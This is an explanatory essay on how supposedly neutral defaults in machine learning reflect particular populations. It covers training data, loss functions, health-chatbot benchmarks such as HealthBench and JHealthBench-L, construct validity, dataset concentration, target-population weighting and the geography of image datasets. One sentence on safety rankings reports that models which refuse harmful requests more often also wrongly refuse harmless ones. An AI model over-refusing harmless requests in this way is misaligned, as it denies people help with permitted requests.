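# Whether "neutral" defaults in machine learning reflect the status quo: benchmarks, losses and assumed users

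## The defaults of machine learning in data, scores, losses and assumed users

Machine learning is the practice of building computer systems by fitting them to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. Anyone who builds or tests such a system has to choose which examples to collect, which answers to treat as correct, how to measure an error, how to summarize a test in one number, and what sort of user to assume. Many of these choices are left to defaults, which take effect when nobody specifies otherwise. Defaults spread easily from one project to the next because researchers reuse each other's datasets and tests.

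Critics argue that many defaults describe a fairly narrow group of people, often American, English-speaking, educated and well represented online, and that the field treats this group as if it were everyone. Part of the dispute is about the status quo, meaning the existing distribution of people, content and influence, which a system built on collected data will reflect to some degree. How much this matters, and to whom, depends on the default, so it helps to follow one system from beginning to end.

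### A health chatbot, from raw text to published score

A chatbot that answers questions about health is built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its developers first collect that text, mostly from the web, and unless they intervene, they get the web's mix of writers. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, measured the mix of languages on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site where developers share models and datasets. English accounted for 57% of the data volume there. It accounts for 42% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and for 18% of the world's speakers. Few companies publish the make-up of their training text, so *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated it by having several downloadable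 models each generate 100,000 sequences and using the languages of the output as a guide to the languages of the training text. By this estimate, the English share is much higher than in Common Crawl.

Training then needs a loss function, the number that training tries to make small, which measures how wrong a prediction is. An LLM predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the usual loss is

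loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

where N is the number of tokens in the training text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum; if it gave a probability of 0.01, the token adds 4.6. The default sits in the division by N. Every token counts the same, so a language, or one country's way of running its clinics, weighs in the average according to how much of the collected text deals with it. Nobody has to prefer English for this to happen. Choosing the model with the lowest mean loss over all examples is average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimization.

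A model trained this far can continue a text but makes a poor adviser. Developers improve it with the help of annotators, people whom they pay or ask to label data or judge outputs, and what these people mark as good is what the model learns to produce. They may live far from the people who will use the chatbot. Of 134 data workers in Kenya whom Wilson and colleagues surveyed, 120 had labeled data, 33 had checked user preferences, and 51 reported working directly for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, at some point. (The respondents were volunteers from one workers' collective, so the shares say little about the workforce as a whole.)

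The finished chatbot is then tested on a benchmark. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric that a research community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods. The metric is a rule that turns results into a single number. A prominent benchmark for health chatbots is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most benchmarks have reference answers that count as correct, which researchers often call ground truth. Open-ended medical advice has no reference answers, so the physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper on a Chinese counterpart,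 counts 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or a danger. The score for one conversation is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a case has criteria worth +9, +6 and −5. An answer that meets only the first and third scores (9 − 5)/15, or 0.27. A model's overall score is the mean over all conversations, or 0 if that mean is negative. People chose which conversations to include, what a good answer contains, and how many points each criterion is worth, such as 9 rather than 4 for calling an ambulance, and each of these choices is a default built into the score.

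Another LLM, GPT-4.1, grades whether an answer meets each criterion. Its grades match doctors' grades about as well as doctors' grades match each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But agreement between doctors can be modest. When pairs of Japanese physicians graded the same chatbot answers for a later study, their agreement beyond chance was 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

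*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) shows how criteria written for one country can penalize a suitable answer in another. The study made two Japanese versions of 79 HealthBench consultations. One was a plain machine translation. For the other, a language model drafted adaptations to Japanese medicine, and physicians selected, corrected and reviewed them. In one case, a model told a user with acute chest pain to call 119 for an ambulance, avoid driving, and consult the advice line #7119, which is suitable advice in Japan. The answer scored 0.84 under the adapted criteria but 0.51 under the translated ones, which gave credit only for Brazilian emergency numbers, because the original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and deducted points for not mentioning aspirin. Of 54 answers from 18 models, 48 earned the 9 points for the emergency call under the adapted criteria,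 and none did under the translated ones.

The reference population of a test is the people whose data or behavior serve as the standard for everyone else. In the chest-pain case, these are patients in Brazil. The target population is the people we want to learn about from a test score, here patients in Japan. When the two populations differ, a test can lose construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. The translated case was meant to measure good advice, but it partly measured knowledge of Brazilian telephone numbers.

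HealthBench also makes assumptions about its users. OpenAI produced its simulated conversations with AI-generated text and with people trying to provoke bad answers. In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey, S and colleagues (2025) ran part of the benchmark on Myna Bolo, a chatbot on sexual and reproductive health for women in an underserved community in Mumbai. They found that many of the questions sounded as if they came from health professionals rather than from the women the team works with. One asked for the official US guidelines on HIV treatment after a needlestick. Another read, in full, "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??". The benchmark's criteria were based on 48 being the writer's age, but Myna Bolo, which was built for women before menopause, interpreted it as hours.

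The process ends with a leaderboard, a public table that ranks systems by their score on one benchmark. An early leaderboard ranked systems on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The textbook chapter *Datasets* reproduces it from the personal website of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, where by February 1999 the error rates ran from 12% down to 0.7%. MNIST became a canonical dataset, one so widely used that results on it are treated as progress on a whole task. The handwriting came from employees of the American Census Bureau and American high school students.

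A ranking can be sound while the scores under it are not. Where Hisada and colleagues could grade identical answers to identical questions, 17.7% of the reworded criteria got a different verdict from their translated originals, against 7.3% when the grader merely marked an unchanged criterion a second time. Among criteria adapted specifically to Japanese care the share was 25.5%. Yet across all 79 cases the mean score moved by only 0.027 and the order of the 18 models stayed much the same, partly because gains and losses canceled out. Someone picking a model from the translated leaderboard would have picked about as well. Someone who wanted to know whether its advice suited Japanese patients would often have been misled. (Some of the changed verdicts have nothing to do with Japan. Over a third of the problems that the physicians fixed in quality control were plain defects in the original,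 such as points deducted for correct first aid.)

### The unmarked norm

Critics of defaults use an idea from linguistics, the unmarked norm, which is a group so taken for granted that it passes for the general case and only other groups get labels. Macrae (2018), in *Taken for Granted*, a review of the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel's book of the same name, gives the example of "working mom", which is an ordinary phrase in English, unlike "working dad". John Q (2020), in the blog post *Unmarked categories*, contrasts "hyphenated Americans" with Americans in general.

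Car safety has a literal assumed user, the crash test dummy. The first regulated dummies in the United States represented a midsize man, and engineers scaled this design up to a large man and down to a small woman, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), a report to Congress from the federal road safety regulator. Regulators and consumer testers still use the average man to represent the average adult. In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (2026), Svensson, Astrid Linder and Anders Kullgren put dummies of an average woman and an average man through the same rear impacts at 16 km/h, using two car seats that had protected women's and men's necks differently in real crashes. The dummies moved noticeably differently, and neither one's results were an adequate guide to the other's. It was the first published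 study to compare average-sized models of both sexes with real injury records in this way.

Machine learning has had similar defaults from early on. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the late 1980s and one of the field's first benchmarks, holds recordings of 630 speakers. *Datasets* reports that 70% of them were men, 91.7% were White, and most worked for Texas Instruments. TIMIT's makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents, but classed them as "auxiliary", along with people who had "extreme speech and/or hearing abnormalities", and left them off the published disc.

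Attaching a label does not by itself solve the problem. Chowdhury's *Neutral Encoding*, an essay on bias in evaluation, describes the standard formula for estimating kidney function, which for two decades included an adjustment for Black patients. Researchers added the adjustment in 1999 to make the formula more accurate. It raised these patients' scores by about 16%, so their kidneys looked healthier than they were and they joined transplant lists later.

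### Three claims that need different evidence

Complaints about defaults often conflate three claims, any of which can be true without the others. The over-representation claim is that a default gives some group more weight than its share of the people concerned. The unequal-performance claim is that the default makes the system work worse for others. The false-universality claim is that people present the default as universal when it is particular.

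A claim of over-representation needs a count of who is in the default and a population to compare it with. The result depends heavily on which population is chosen. English's share of the Hugging Face Hub is more than three times its share of the world's speakers, but only about 1.4 times its share of web pages, and neither ratio is much use for judging a chatbot for one community in Mumbai. The count also has to be exact about who is missing. American crash tests lack a dummy representing the average-sized woman, but it would be wrong to say they leave out women, since the regulations already include a small female dummy.

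A model can be more accurate for a group that is under-represented in its data. The Adult dataset, widely used in fairness research, comes from the 1994 US census, in which Black Americans were a minority. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. *Datasets* reports that a standard model is right about 85% of the time overall and 91% of the time for Black people. Accuracy is higher for Black people because almost none of those in the data earned that much, so "no" is nearly always the right guess. Defaults can also cause problems when they come from a group that isn't dominant. Brazil does not dominate medical AI, yet a Brazilian standard gave low scores to good answers for Japan.

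The claim of unequal performance requires disaggregated results, which are scores reported separately for each group instead of as one average, from a test that is valid for every group. Such results can establish a gap but not its cause. For example, NHTSA estimates that women were 18.3% more likely than men to die in a comparable crash in cars of model years 1960 to 2009, and 6.3% more likely in those of 2010 to 2020. Women have higher odds of most moderate or worse injuries in frontal crashes, while most of the differences in side and rear crashes are not statistically significant. These figures cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of crash-test dummy. In a study of fatal crashes, factors such as age, height, seat position and seat belt use played a part for 32% of the women and 18% of the men. Attributing a gap to a default requires a comparison in which only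 the default changes.

The chest-pain case is such a comparison, but the score changed while the advice was equally good both times. A default in the training data can make a system worse, whereas a default in a test can make a good system look bad, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. When Myna Bolo was asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, it named rohu, katla and pomfret, and lost points because the criteria listed fish from the American market. Dey and colleagues collected several such cases, but their study is small, some of its authors are from the organization that makes the chatbot, and it doesn't count how many low scores were undeserved. A Kenyan team faulted HealthBench in 2025 for Western clinical assumptions and neglect of tropical diseases, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that nobody ran an evaluation. The team's criticism therefore addresses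 the benchmark's contents without measuring the effects on patients.

The evidence for false universality is in how people describe benchmarks. ImageNet's creators said their large collection of labeled photographs offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". GLUE's creators described their set of language tests as a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding", although every test is in English. Raji and colleagues quote both and object that such benchmarks cover less than their makers and users claim. This objection would hold even if every system worked equally well for everyone, but describing a benchmark's scope accurately answers it. JHealthBench-L, for example, is far narrower than HealthBench but avoids the criticism because its full title says that it is for Japan.

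## Can a benchmark be neutral? The argument and the replies

Some critics hold that no benchmark can be neutral, even if its title accurately describes its scope. The conclusions they draw from this range from a modest point about selection to a charge of injustice, and some are better supported than others.

### Three arguments against neutrality

In her essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988), the historian of science Donna Haraway argued that people always know the world from somewhere, with particular bodies, instruments and interests. She called the pretense of seeing everything from nowhere the "god trick". She also rejected the idea that all views are equally good, which she considered the same trick in another form. She argued that researchers become more objective by making clear where they stand, so that others can hold them accountable.

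Raji and colleagues cite Haraway for their claim that no dataset is neutral or universal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Particular people, with particular interests and resources, select what goes into a dataset.
2. Every selection leaves things out, and what these people leave out depends partly on their interests and resources.
3. A neutral or universal dataset would have to be free of such selection.
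4. So no dataset is neutral or universal.

The selection can be quite casual. GLUE's creators began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and discarded most of them, mainly for practical reasons such as licensing. The argument is sound, but it proves little about any particular benchmark. A road map also leaves out most of a country and is still useful to drivers. Raji and colleagues themselves accept that benchmarks are useful.

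Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, look more closely at where values come in, by comparing benchmarks with IQ tests. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, the philosophers' term for one that describes and evaluates at the same time. To call someone open-minded, for example, is both to report how they behave and to praise them for it. Their argument can be put like this:

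1. No test can cover every task, so someone has to choose which ones to include.
2. Facts alone cannot settle which tasks matter, because that depends on what we want people or machines to be able to do.
3. What we want depends on our ethical and political values.
4. So every benchmark, like every IQ test, embodies such values.

Some psychologists have tried to avoid this conclusion with statistics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Spearman's *g* is a statistical estimate of whatever the scores have in common, so researchers can study it without first defining intelligence. But the calculation doesn't show why *g* matters. Psychologists usually argue that it does by showing that IQ scores predict health, education and careers, which matter because people value them. Benchmark designers face the same choice when they decide what scores should predict outside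 the test.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li still give neutrality a limited role. Once researchers have settled the tasks and the standards of evidence, they should judge the results by the evidence alone. A benchmark can therefore be impartial among competing models. In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) compare a competition's dataset to a basketball court, whose lines are the same for every team. The comparison also shows the limits of this impartiality, since rules that treat both teams alike can still favor tall players.

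However, the history of IQ testing is better evidence that values enter benchmarks than that benchmarks do similar damage. A child can be refused a place at a school directly because of a low IQ score, whereas benchmarks score products, and any harm to people depends on what others then build, buy or approve.

*The Benchmark Trap*, by Branford and Kraft (2026), makes the most serious accusation. They use the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm and other people's appear partial or deficient. This is close to the unmarked norm, with the addition of a claim about power. Applied to benchmarks, the argument has these steps:

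1. The most influential benchmarks come from a few well-funded institutions, mostly Western, and reflect their makers' priorities.
2. Researchers, buyers and journalists treat the scores as measures of quality in general.
3. Developers build systems to get high scores.
4. So a few institutions' standards become everyone's, and work by other standards looks marginal.
5. Powerful companies could change this arrangement but have not done so.
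6. So the arrangement is an avoidable structural injustice.

The last phrase comes from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, whose example is homelessness in a rich state. Such a result can follow from many people acting acceptably, without anyone intending it, but someone has the power to end it. So Branford and Kraft don't accuse most researchers of wrongdoing.

### From values to harm

Every choice involves values, but that does not show that any given choice harms anyone. A benchmark that speakers of a neglected language designed to improve chatbots in that language would involve values too. If involving values were itself an objection, it would apply equally to that benchmark and the ones critics want to replace.

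To show that a benchmark harms a group, a critic needs three further premises: the benchmark measures performance for that group badly or not at all, somebody relies on it for a decision that affects the group, and a feasible alternative would have led to a better decision.

Branford and Kraft describe one way a benchmark could affect which data developers collect. Data are expensive to collect and label. If most questions in a popular benchmark are about the West, a developer who pays for data about other regions gets no higher score for it, so developers collect less of it and their models become less accurate about those regions. The incentive is plausible, but Branford and Kraft don't measure how much more of this data developers would collect under a different benchmark.

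In an experiment, Uzunoglu, Li and Khashabi found that averaging over a dataset with unequal numbers of questions per topic can hide a model's weakness on the rarer topics. Branford and Kraft, who cite the experiment, expect the same to hold for demographic groups. This seems reasonable because the arithmetic is the same, but each benchmark has to be checked to see whether its average hides a weakness.

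### Checking construct validity

Construct validity offers a more tractable line of criticism, because researchers can collect evidence about it. The concept comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for things they could not observe directly, such as personality. Several kinds of evidence bear on it:

- Content validity: the questions cover all the important parts of the quality.
- Predictive validity: the scores forecast performance outside the test.
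- Convergent validity: the scores agree with those from other tests of the same quality.
- Discriminant validity: the scores agree less with those from tests of different qualities.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, which leaves about 41% of the papers with a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

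Benchmark designers often chose material for convenience, and 12.3% of the benchmarks consisted entirely of readily available material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built from AIME inherits that choice, so a model's score may be weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

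The review's percentages are rough. When two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Branford and Kraft cite it in concluding that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but it doesn't show this, because Bean and colleagues counted what authors reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never provided evidence of that.

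Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test the benchmarks themselves. They dropped eight that had technical problems or showed too little difference between models, then compared the rankings on the remaining 48. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models similarly.

BBQ is a widely used bias benchmark, and often the only one whose results companies report when they release a model. One of its questions is which of two people who go to the gym together, John or Maria, is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy behaves more like a reasoning score than a bias score. Desai and colleagues found that its correlation with reasoning benchmarks was stronger, on average, than its correlation with other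 bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Model rankings also depended more on a benchmark's design than on the group it was about. A benchmark's gender-bias rankings were closer to its own racial-bias rankings than to the gender-bias rankings from other benchmarks. Someone who picks a model for its low gender bias might pick a different one after switching benchmarks.

One benchmark in the DecodingTrust collection raises the question of what should count as an error. As with the Adult dataset, the model predicts who earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education. It scores worse the more its predictions differ across race and gender. But incomes do differ between groups, so a model that reflects existing inequality more accurately may get a worse score. An economist describing the status quo would want the predictions to include those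 differences, while a lender might want a system that ignores them, and validation cannot decide between these uses.

Weak agreement between bias benchmarks doesn't prove that they are badly made. Bias may consist of several separate things, in which case valid tests of different parts could disagree. But then labeling a single score "bias" overstates what any of these tests measures.

### How a dataset becomes canonical and stays so

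A poor test matters more because researchers can't easily replace it. Orr and Kang trace this difficulty to the 1960s, when W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and ten digits, which produced 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories requested copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the data for the cost of copying and shipping. The data became the standard, although he described them as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard".

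Sharing the data gave separate laboratories a common basis for comparing recognition methods, which they had previously lacked. One method had scored 78.4% in its inventors' own test, but only 19.6% when Highleyman and his colleague reproduced it and ran it on their characters.

Orr and Kang describe a process that is still familiar. A team picks a dataset, perhaps because it is available, and its model does well. Anyone who wants to claim an improvement must then report results on the same data. Each new paper adds a citation, and people come to treat the citations as a sign of quality. A better dataset is expensive to build, and its makers usually have to present it alongside the old one, so the process can continue even if no one believes the old dataset is ideal.

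For *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured the concentration that results. They used Papers With Code, a public catalog of machine learning papers and datasets, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each task. Economists use this number for income inequality. Here it is 0 if researchers use all datasets equally and approaches 1 if they use only one. For *n* datasets, where dataset *i* has *xᵢ* uses and the mean is *m*,

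G = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2*n*²*m*)

Koch and colleagues multiplied G by *n*/(*n* − 1) to correct for small samples. Suppose a task has four datasets, one with 70 uses and three with 10 each. The sum, which counts each pair in both orders, is 360 and the denominator is 800, so G is 0.45, or 0.60 after the correction. The median task in 2020 had a coefficient of 0.60. After controlling for the size and age of tasks, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, though concentration grew more slowly in language tasks.

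Researchers also used datasets for tasks other than the ones they were designed for. In the median task, researchers used a dataset from another task 57.8% of the time, although 62.5% of the distinct datasets used were made for the task itself. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used data created for that purpose. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of the 43,140 uses in the whole catalog.

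Concentration also has good explanations. Koch and colleagues point out that a field needs some agreement on a test before it can learn whether the test is any good, and that only a few institutions can afford large datasets or get access to material such as medical records. They mostly avoid judging the trends they found. Their figures show who has the opportunity to set defaults, but finding out who benefits from those defaults would require examining the datasets.

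Later work finds similar habits. *DataFinder* (2023), a study of how to recommend datasets to researchers, found that in every field, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) also found that research on recommender systems, which suggest products or films, relies heavily on a few datasets and uses many others only rarely.

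Withdrawing a dataset may not end its use. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) counted eight machine learning systems that used MegaFace and four that used MS-Celeb-1M, two face datasets their makers had withdrawn. The numbers are small, and they don't show whether anyone adopted the data after it was withdrawn.

In companies' announcements of new models, by contrast, benchmark use is fragmented. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. A few, including AIME 2025, were widely shared. A company announcing a model therefore has considerable freedom to choose the tests by which the public will judge it. This doesn't show that concentration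 has reversed, because Koch and colleagues studied research papers. Companies also have a growing role in writing the tests. Industry accounted for 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors overall and 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025.

### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the critics' complaints. In an essay for the institute he lists narrow research goals, gaming, social bias and the exploitation of annotators, and then writes, "All of this is true." He still thinks that benchmarks have worked, for reasons that can be set out as follows:

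1. Researchers use a benchmark mainly to find out which of several models is better.
2. For this purpose the test has to put the models in the right order, and the scores themselves can be wrong.
3. The order carries over to new data to a surprising degree, even when the scores do not.
4. So a flawed and unrepresentative benchmark can still drive progress.

The evidence for the third premise comes mainly from image recognition. CIFAR-10 contains only tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, but popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on the far larger ImageNet. Rankings on ImageNet also carry over well to many other datasets. For a harder test, researchers built ImageNot from noisy web material, making it as different from ImageNet as they could while keeping the same size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the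 designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

This is a strong reply to the claim that we can learn nothing from a biased benchmark. ImageNet's winners kept their lead on ImageNot, which they should have lost if ImageNet had rewarded only skill at its own selection of photographs. The reply also fits the results from JHealthBench-L, where adapting the criteria to Japan changed many verdicts but left the ranking of the models much the same.

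Desai and colleagues extend the evidence to language models. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks agreed with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as closely as rankings within each group agreed with each other. So someone who wants the generally stronger model can often rely on an imperfect test. But the same result suggests that benchmarks with different names may be measuring one general ability, much as *g* summarizes performance across a set of mental tests. If so, a high score can't show that a model has the particular ability the benchmark is named for. The study also provides little evidence about other languages, because it left out benchmarks in non-Latin scripts.

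Rankings are less dependable for safety. In the same study, models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, so the top model depends on which mistake one considers worse. Later evidence on text benchmarks shows that rankings can also change on questions about particular cultures.

Hardt himself says that the old stability does not fully extend to language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, so a weaker model may win because it has seen more material like the test. He proposes giving every model the same extra training for the task before comparing them. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates a separate problem, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top. If each company highlights different benchmarks, as many did in 2025, buyers may have no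 common ranking to consult.

### What a stable ranking leaves open

Suppose one speech recognizer gets 95% of words right for speakers of one dialect and 70% for speakers of another, while a competitor gets 90% and 60%. The ranking is the same for both groups, so a hospital that has already decided to buy one of the two can use either group's results to choose. But the better system still gets 30% of the second group's words wrong, compared with 5% of the first group's, and the hospital can't learn this from the ranking.

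Hardt's argument therefore doesn't address complaints about absolute performance, and he doesn't claim that it does. He stresses that scores fail to carry over even between similar datasets, which should worry anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to use. Kiri Wagstaff, whom Raji and colleagues quote, observed in 2012 that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, but someone who wants to eat a wild mushroom may need 99% or more. A mushroom classifier could therefore rank first and still be too inaccurate to use safely.

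The size of a gap can also be hard to interpret. *AI benchmarking has a Y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the share of tasks a model completes from a mixed collection can be used to rank models roughly but is unreliable for judging how far apart they are. A ten-point difference between groups may likewise come from errors on trivial questions or from dangerous mistakes, so a critic who reports a gap has to show what it means in practice.

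ImageNot is also limited as evidence about people. It retrained each design on the new data, so its result shows that good designs remain good when developers collect fresh data and train again. But a patient or job applicant deals with a finished model, trained on whatever data its developer collected. Even the best design may serve them poorly if that data included few people like them.

A ranking also covers only the models that exist. If every developer neglects the same language, all their models can be poor at it while the ranking stays stable. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li worry about a related form of path dependence, in which success on current benchmarks attracts money and talent to one kind of model and alternatives fall further behind. Hardt's evidence shows that competition selected good designs from those available, but it can't show what researchers would have built if they had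 been competing on something else.

### Four possible target populations

To judge absolute performance, we have to decide whose experience counts and how much. Four answers are common: weight people as they appear among present users, weight them as they appear in the world population, give each group equal weight, or look only at the group that the system serves worst. An invented example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose group 1 makes up 80% of present users and 20% of the world population, group 2 makes up 15% and 30%, and group 3 makes up 5% and 50%. Four models have these percentages of correct answers:

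| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Present users | World population | Equal weight per group | Worst served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 50 | **89** | 65 | 72 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 88 | 69 | **76** | 73 | 60 |
| C | 85 | 88 | 60 | 84 | 73 | **78** | 60 |
| D | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | **72** |

Each model wins under one of the four rules. Even if every answer were graded without error, the evaluators would still have to decide whom the test is for before they could choose a winner.

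Weighting a benchmark by current users makes sense for a company checking how well it serves its customers, but it also preserves the status quo. People who get bad answers may stop using the product, which raises the average score, and others may never have started because it didn't work in their language. Choosing this weighting implies that a developer owes more to its current users than to people it might have served.

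If the target is the world population, each person counts equally, whether or not they have access to the product. This suits claims about benefiting humanity. But a community of 100,000 people has almost no effect on the result, so a system could fail all of them without visibly changing its score. World population would also be a strange target for a local service such as Myna Bolo.

Weighting each group equally keeps small groups from disappearing in the average, but it makes a member of a small group count for more than a member of a large one. The result also depends on how evaluators define the groups. If they split one language into two dialects and count each as a group, its speakers' combined weight roughly doubles. Deciding which differences between people deserve a separate group is therefore part of the value judgment.

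Judging a model only by its worst-served group gives priority to the worst off, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls defended in his theory of justice. It rules out accepting very poor service for a few in exchange for a higher average. But choosing model D over model A on this basis lowers accuracy for group 1, which contains most present users, from 95% to 72%. If a group has only a few test questions, chance may also determine which group appears to be the worst served.

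When one model is better than another for every group, it wins under all four rules. Hardt's evidence suggests that such cases may be common among image-recognition designs, although it comes from comparing datasets, not groups of people. The choice of rule matters most when models have different strengths, but it affects the scores even when the winner stays the same. Model A's accuracy can be 89% or 50% for the same answers, depending on the rule.

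Once someone has stated the target population, much of the rest is empirical. Researchers can check whether the test questions resemble what that population asks and whether the scores predict how well the system serves it. Reporting results by group also lets readers apply their own weights, so a health ministry and a software company can reach different decisions from the same table. But readers can weight only the groups that the evaluators chose to distinguish, which is one reason to involve the people affected before the test is built.

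## Whose faces and homes the standard image datasets show

Researchers can report results by group only if they know which group each example belongs to, and most image datasets don't record this. The photographs come from the web, usually with no reliable information about who is in them or where they were taken. Researchers have therefore had to work out afterwards whom the datasets show, or build new datasets with better records.

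### How a photograph gets into a dataset

The makers of early image datasets usually took a list of English nouns and searched sites such as Flickr for photographs with matching tags, as DeVries, Misra and colleagues describe in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019). This method misses photographs tagged only in other languages, and a garment or festival with no English name never becomes a category. Even an exact translation can bring up different pictures. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, the results looked clearly different.

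The labels themselves can also be specific to one place or culture. For *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web images that matched particular labels and came from communities they identified with. The participants had trouble with some labels, such as "infielder" (a baseball position) and "Captain America".

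Newer datasets are far larger, with billions of images that developers collect from the web along with captions from the same pages. The caption is often the alt-text, which describes the picture for people who can't see it. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from these pairs to score how well an image and a text match. To recognize an object, CLIP compares the photograph with a list of possible labels and picks the best match.

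Many captions have little to do with their images, so developers often use a model like CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that match poorly. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, compared two filtered collections with an unfiltered English sample of the same size, 5 billion pairs. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered data did best on tests with mostly Western content, such as ImageNet. On tests of cultural diversity, models trained on either filtered collection did worse than those trained on the unfiltered sample. This is probably because a filter is worse at matching captions to images of things that were rare in its own training data, so it discards accurate captions of those things.

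Developers also choose the mix of languages. For *SigLIP 2*, a family of vision-language models from Google DeepMind, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) drew on images with text in 109 languages and took 90% of the training pairs from English pages. They chose this share to balance results on English and multilingual benchmarks. English made up only 35% of the unfiltered web collection that Wang and colleagues built. The SigLIP 2 mix is a documented case of the incentive that Branford and Kraft describe, in which the available tests influence what data developers use.

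Seven languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Maori, together made up 0.8% of Wang and colleagues' collection. Raising each to 1% improved results in those languages and only slightly lowered results in the well-represented ones.

Few people who use a dataset think about the decisions made in building it. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, compare datasets to infrastructure, which people stop noticing when it works. Once researchers use a dataset routinely, they tend to treat it as a neutral scientific object.

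### Which countries appear

Shankar and colleagues used text, web metadata and other clues to estimate where the images in two datasets, ImageNet and Open Images, came from. About 45% of the ImageNet images they could locate came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India, the world's two most populous countries. In Open Images, 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. They could locate only about 2 million of the roughly 9 million images in Open Images, and a smaller share of ImageNet, so the rest may have a different mix.

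They then tested two classifiers, one trained on each dataset, on the pictures from Hyderabad. Both were much less likely to recognize these bridegrooms than the ones in the standard test sets, and the ImageNet classifier often labeled them "chain mail". In a second test, with web images from 15 countries, the Open Images classifier gave American bridegrooms high confidence scores, but its scores for Ethiopian and Pakistani ones were much less consistent. Some other labels showed no such difference. The tools used to collect both sets of pictures rely on image classifiers and may have removed the hardest cases, so the true differences could be larger.

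Later audits have mostly used captions. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three large English-language datasets. A language model identified countries from the place names in the captions, and a classifier checked that the thing was in the picture. Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to African countries and 1.8% to South American ones. In Spanish captions from one of the same sources, South America's share was 26.4%.

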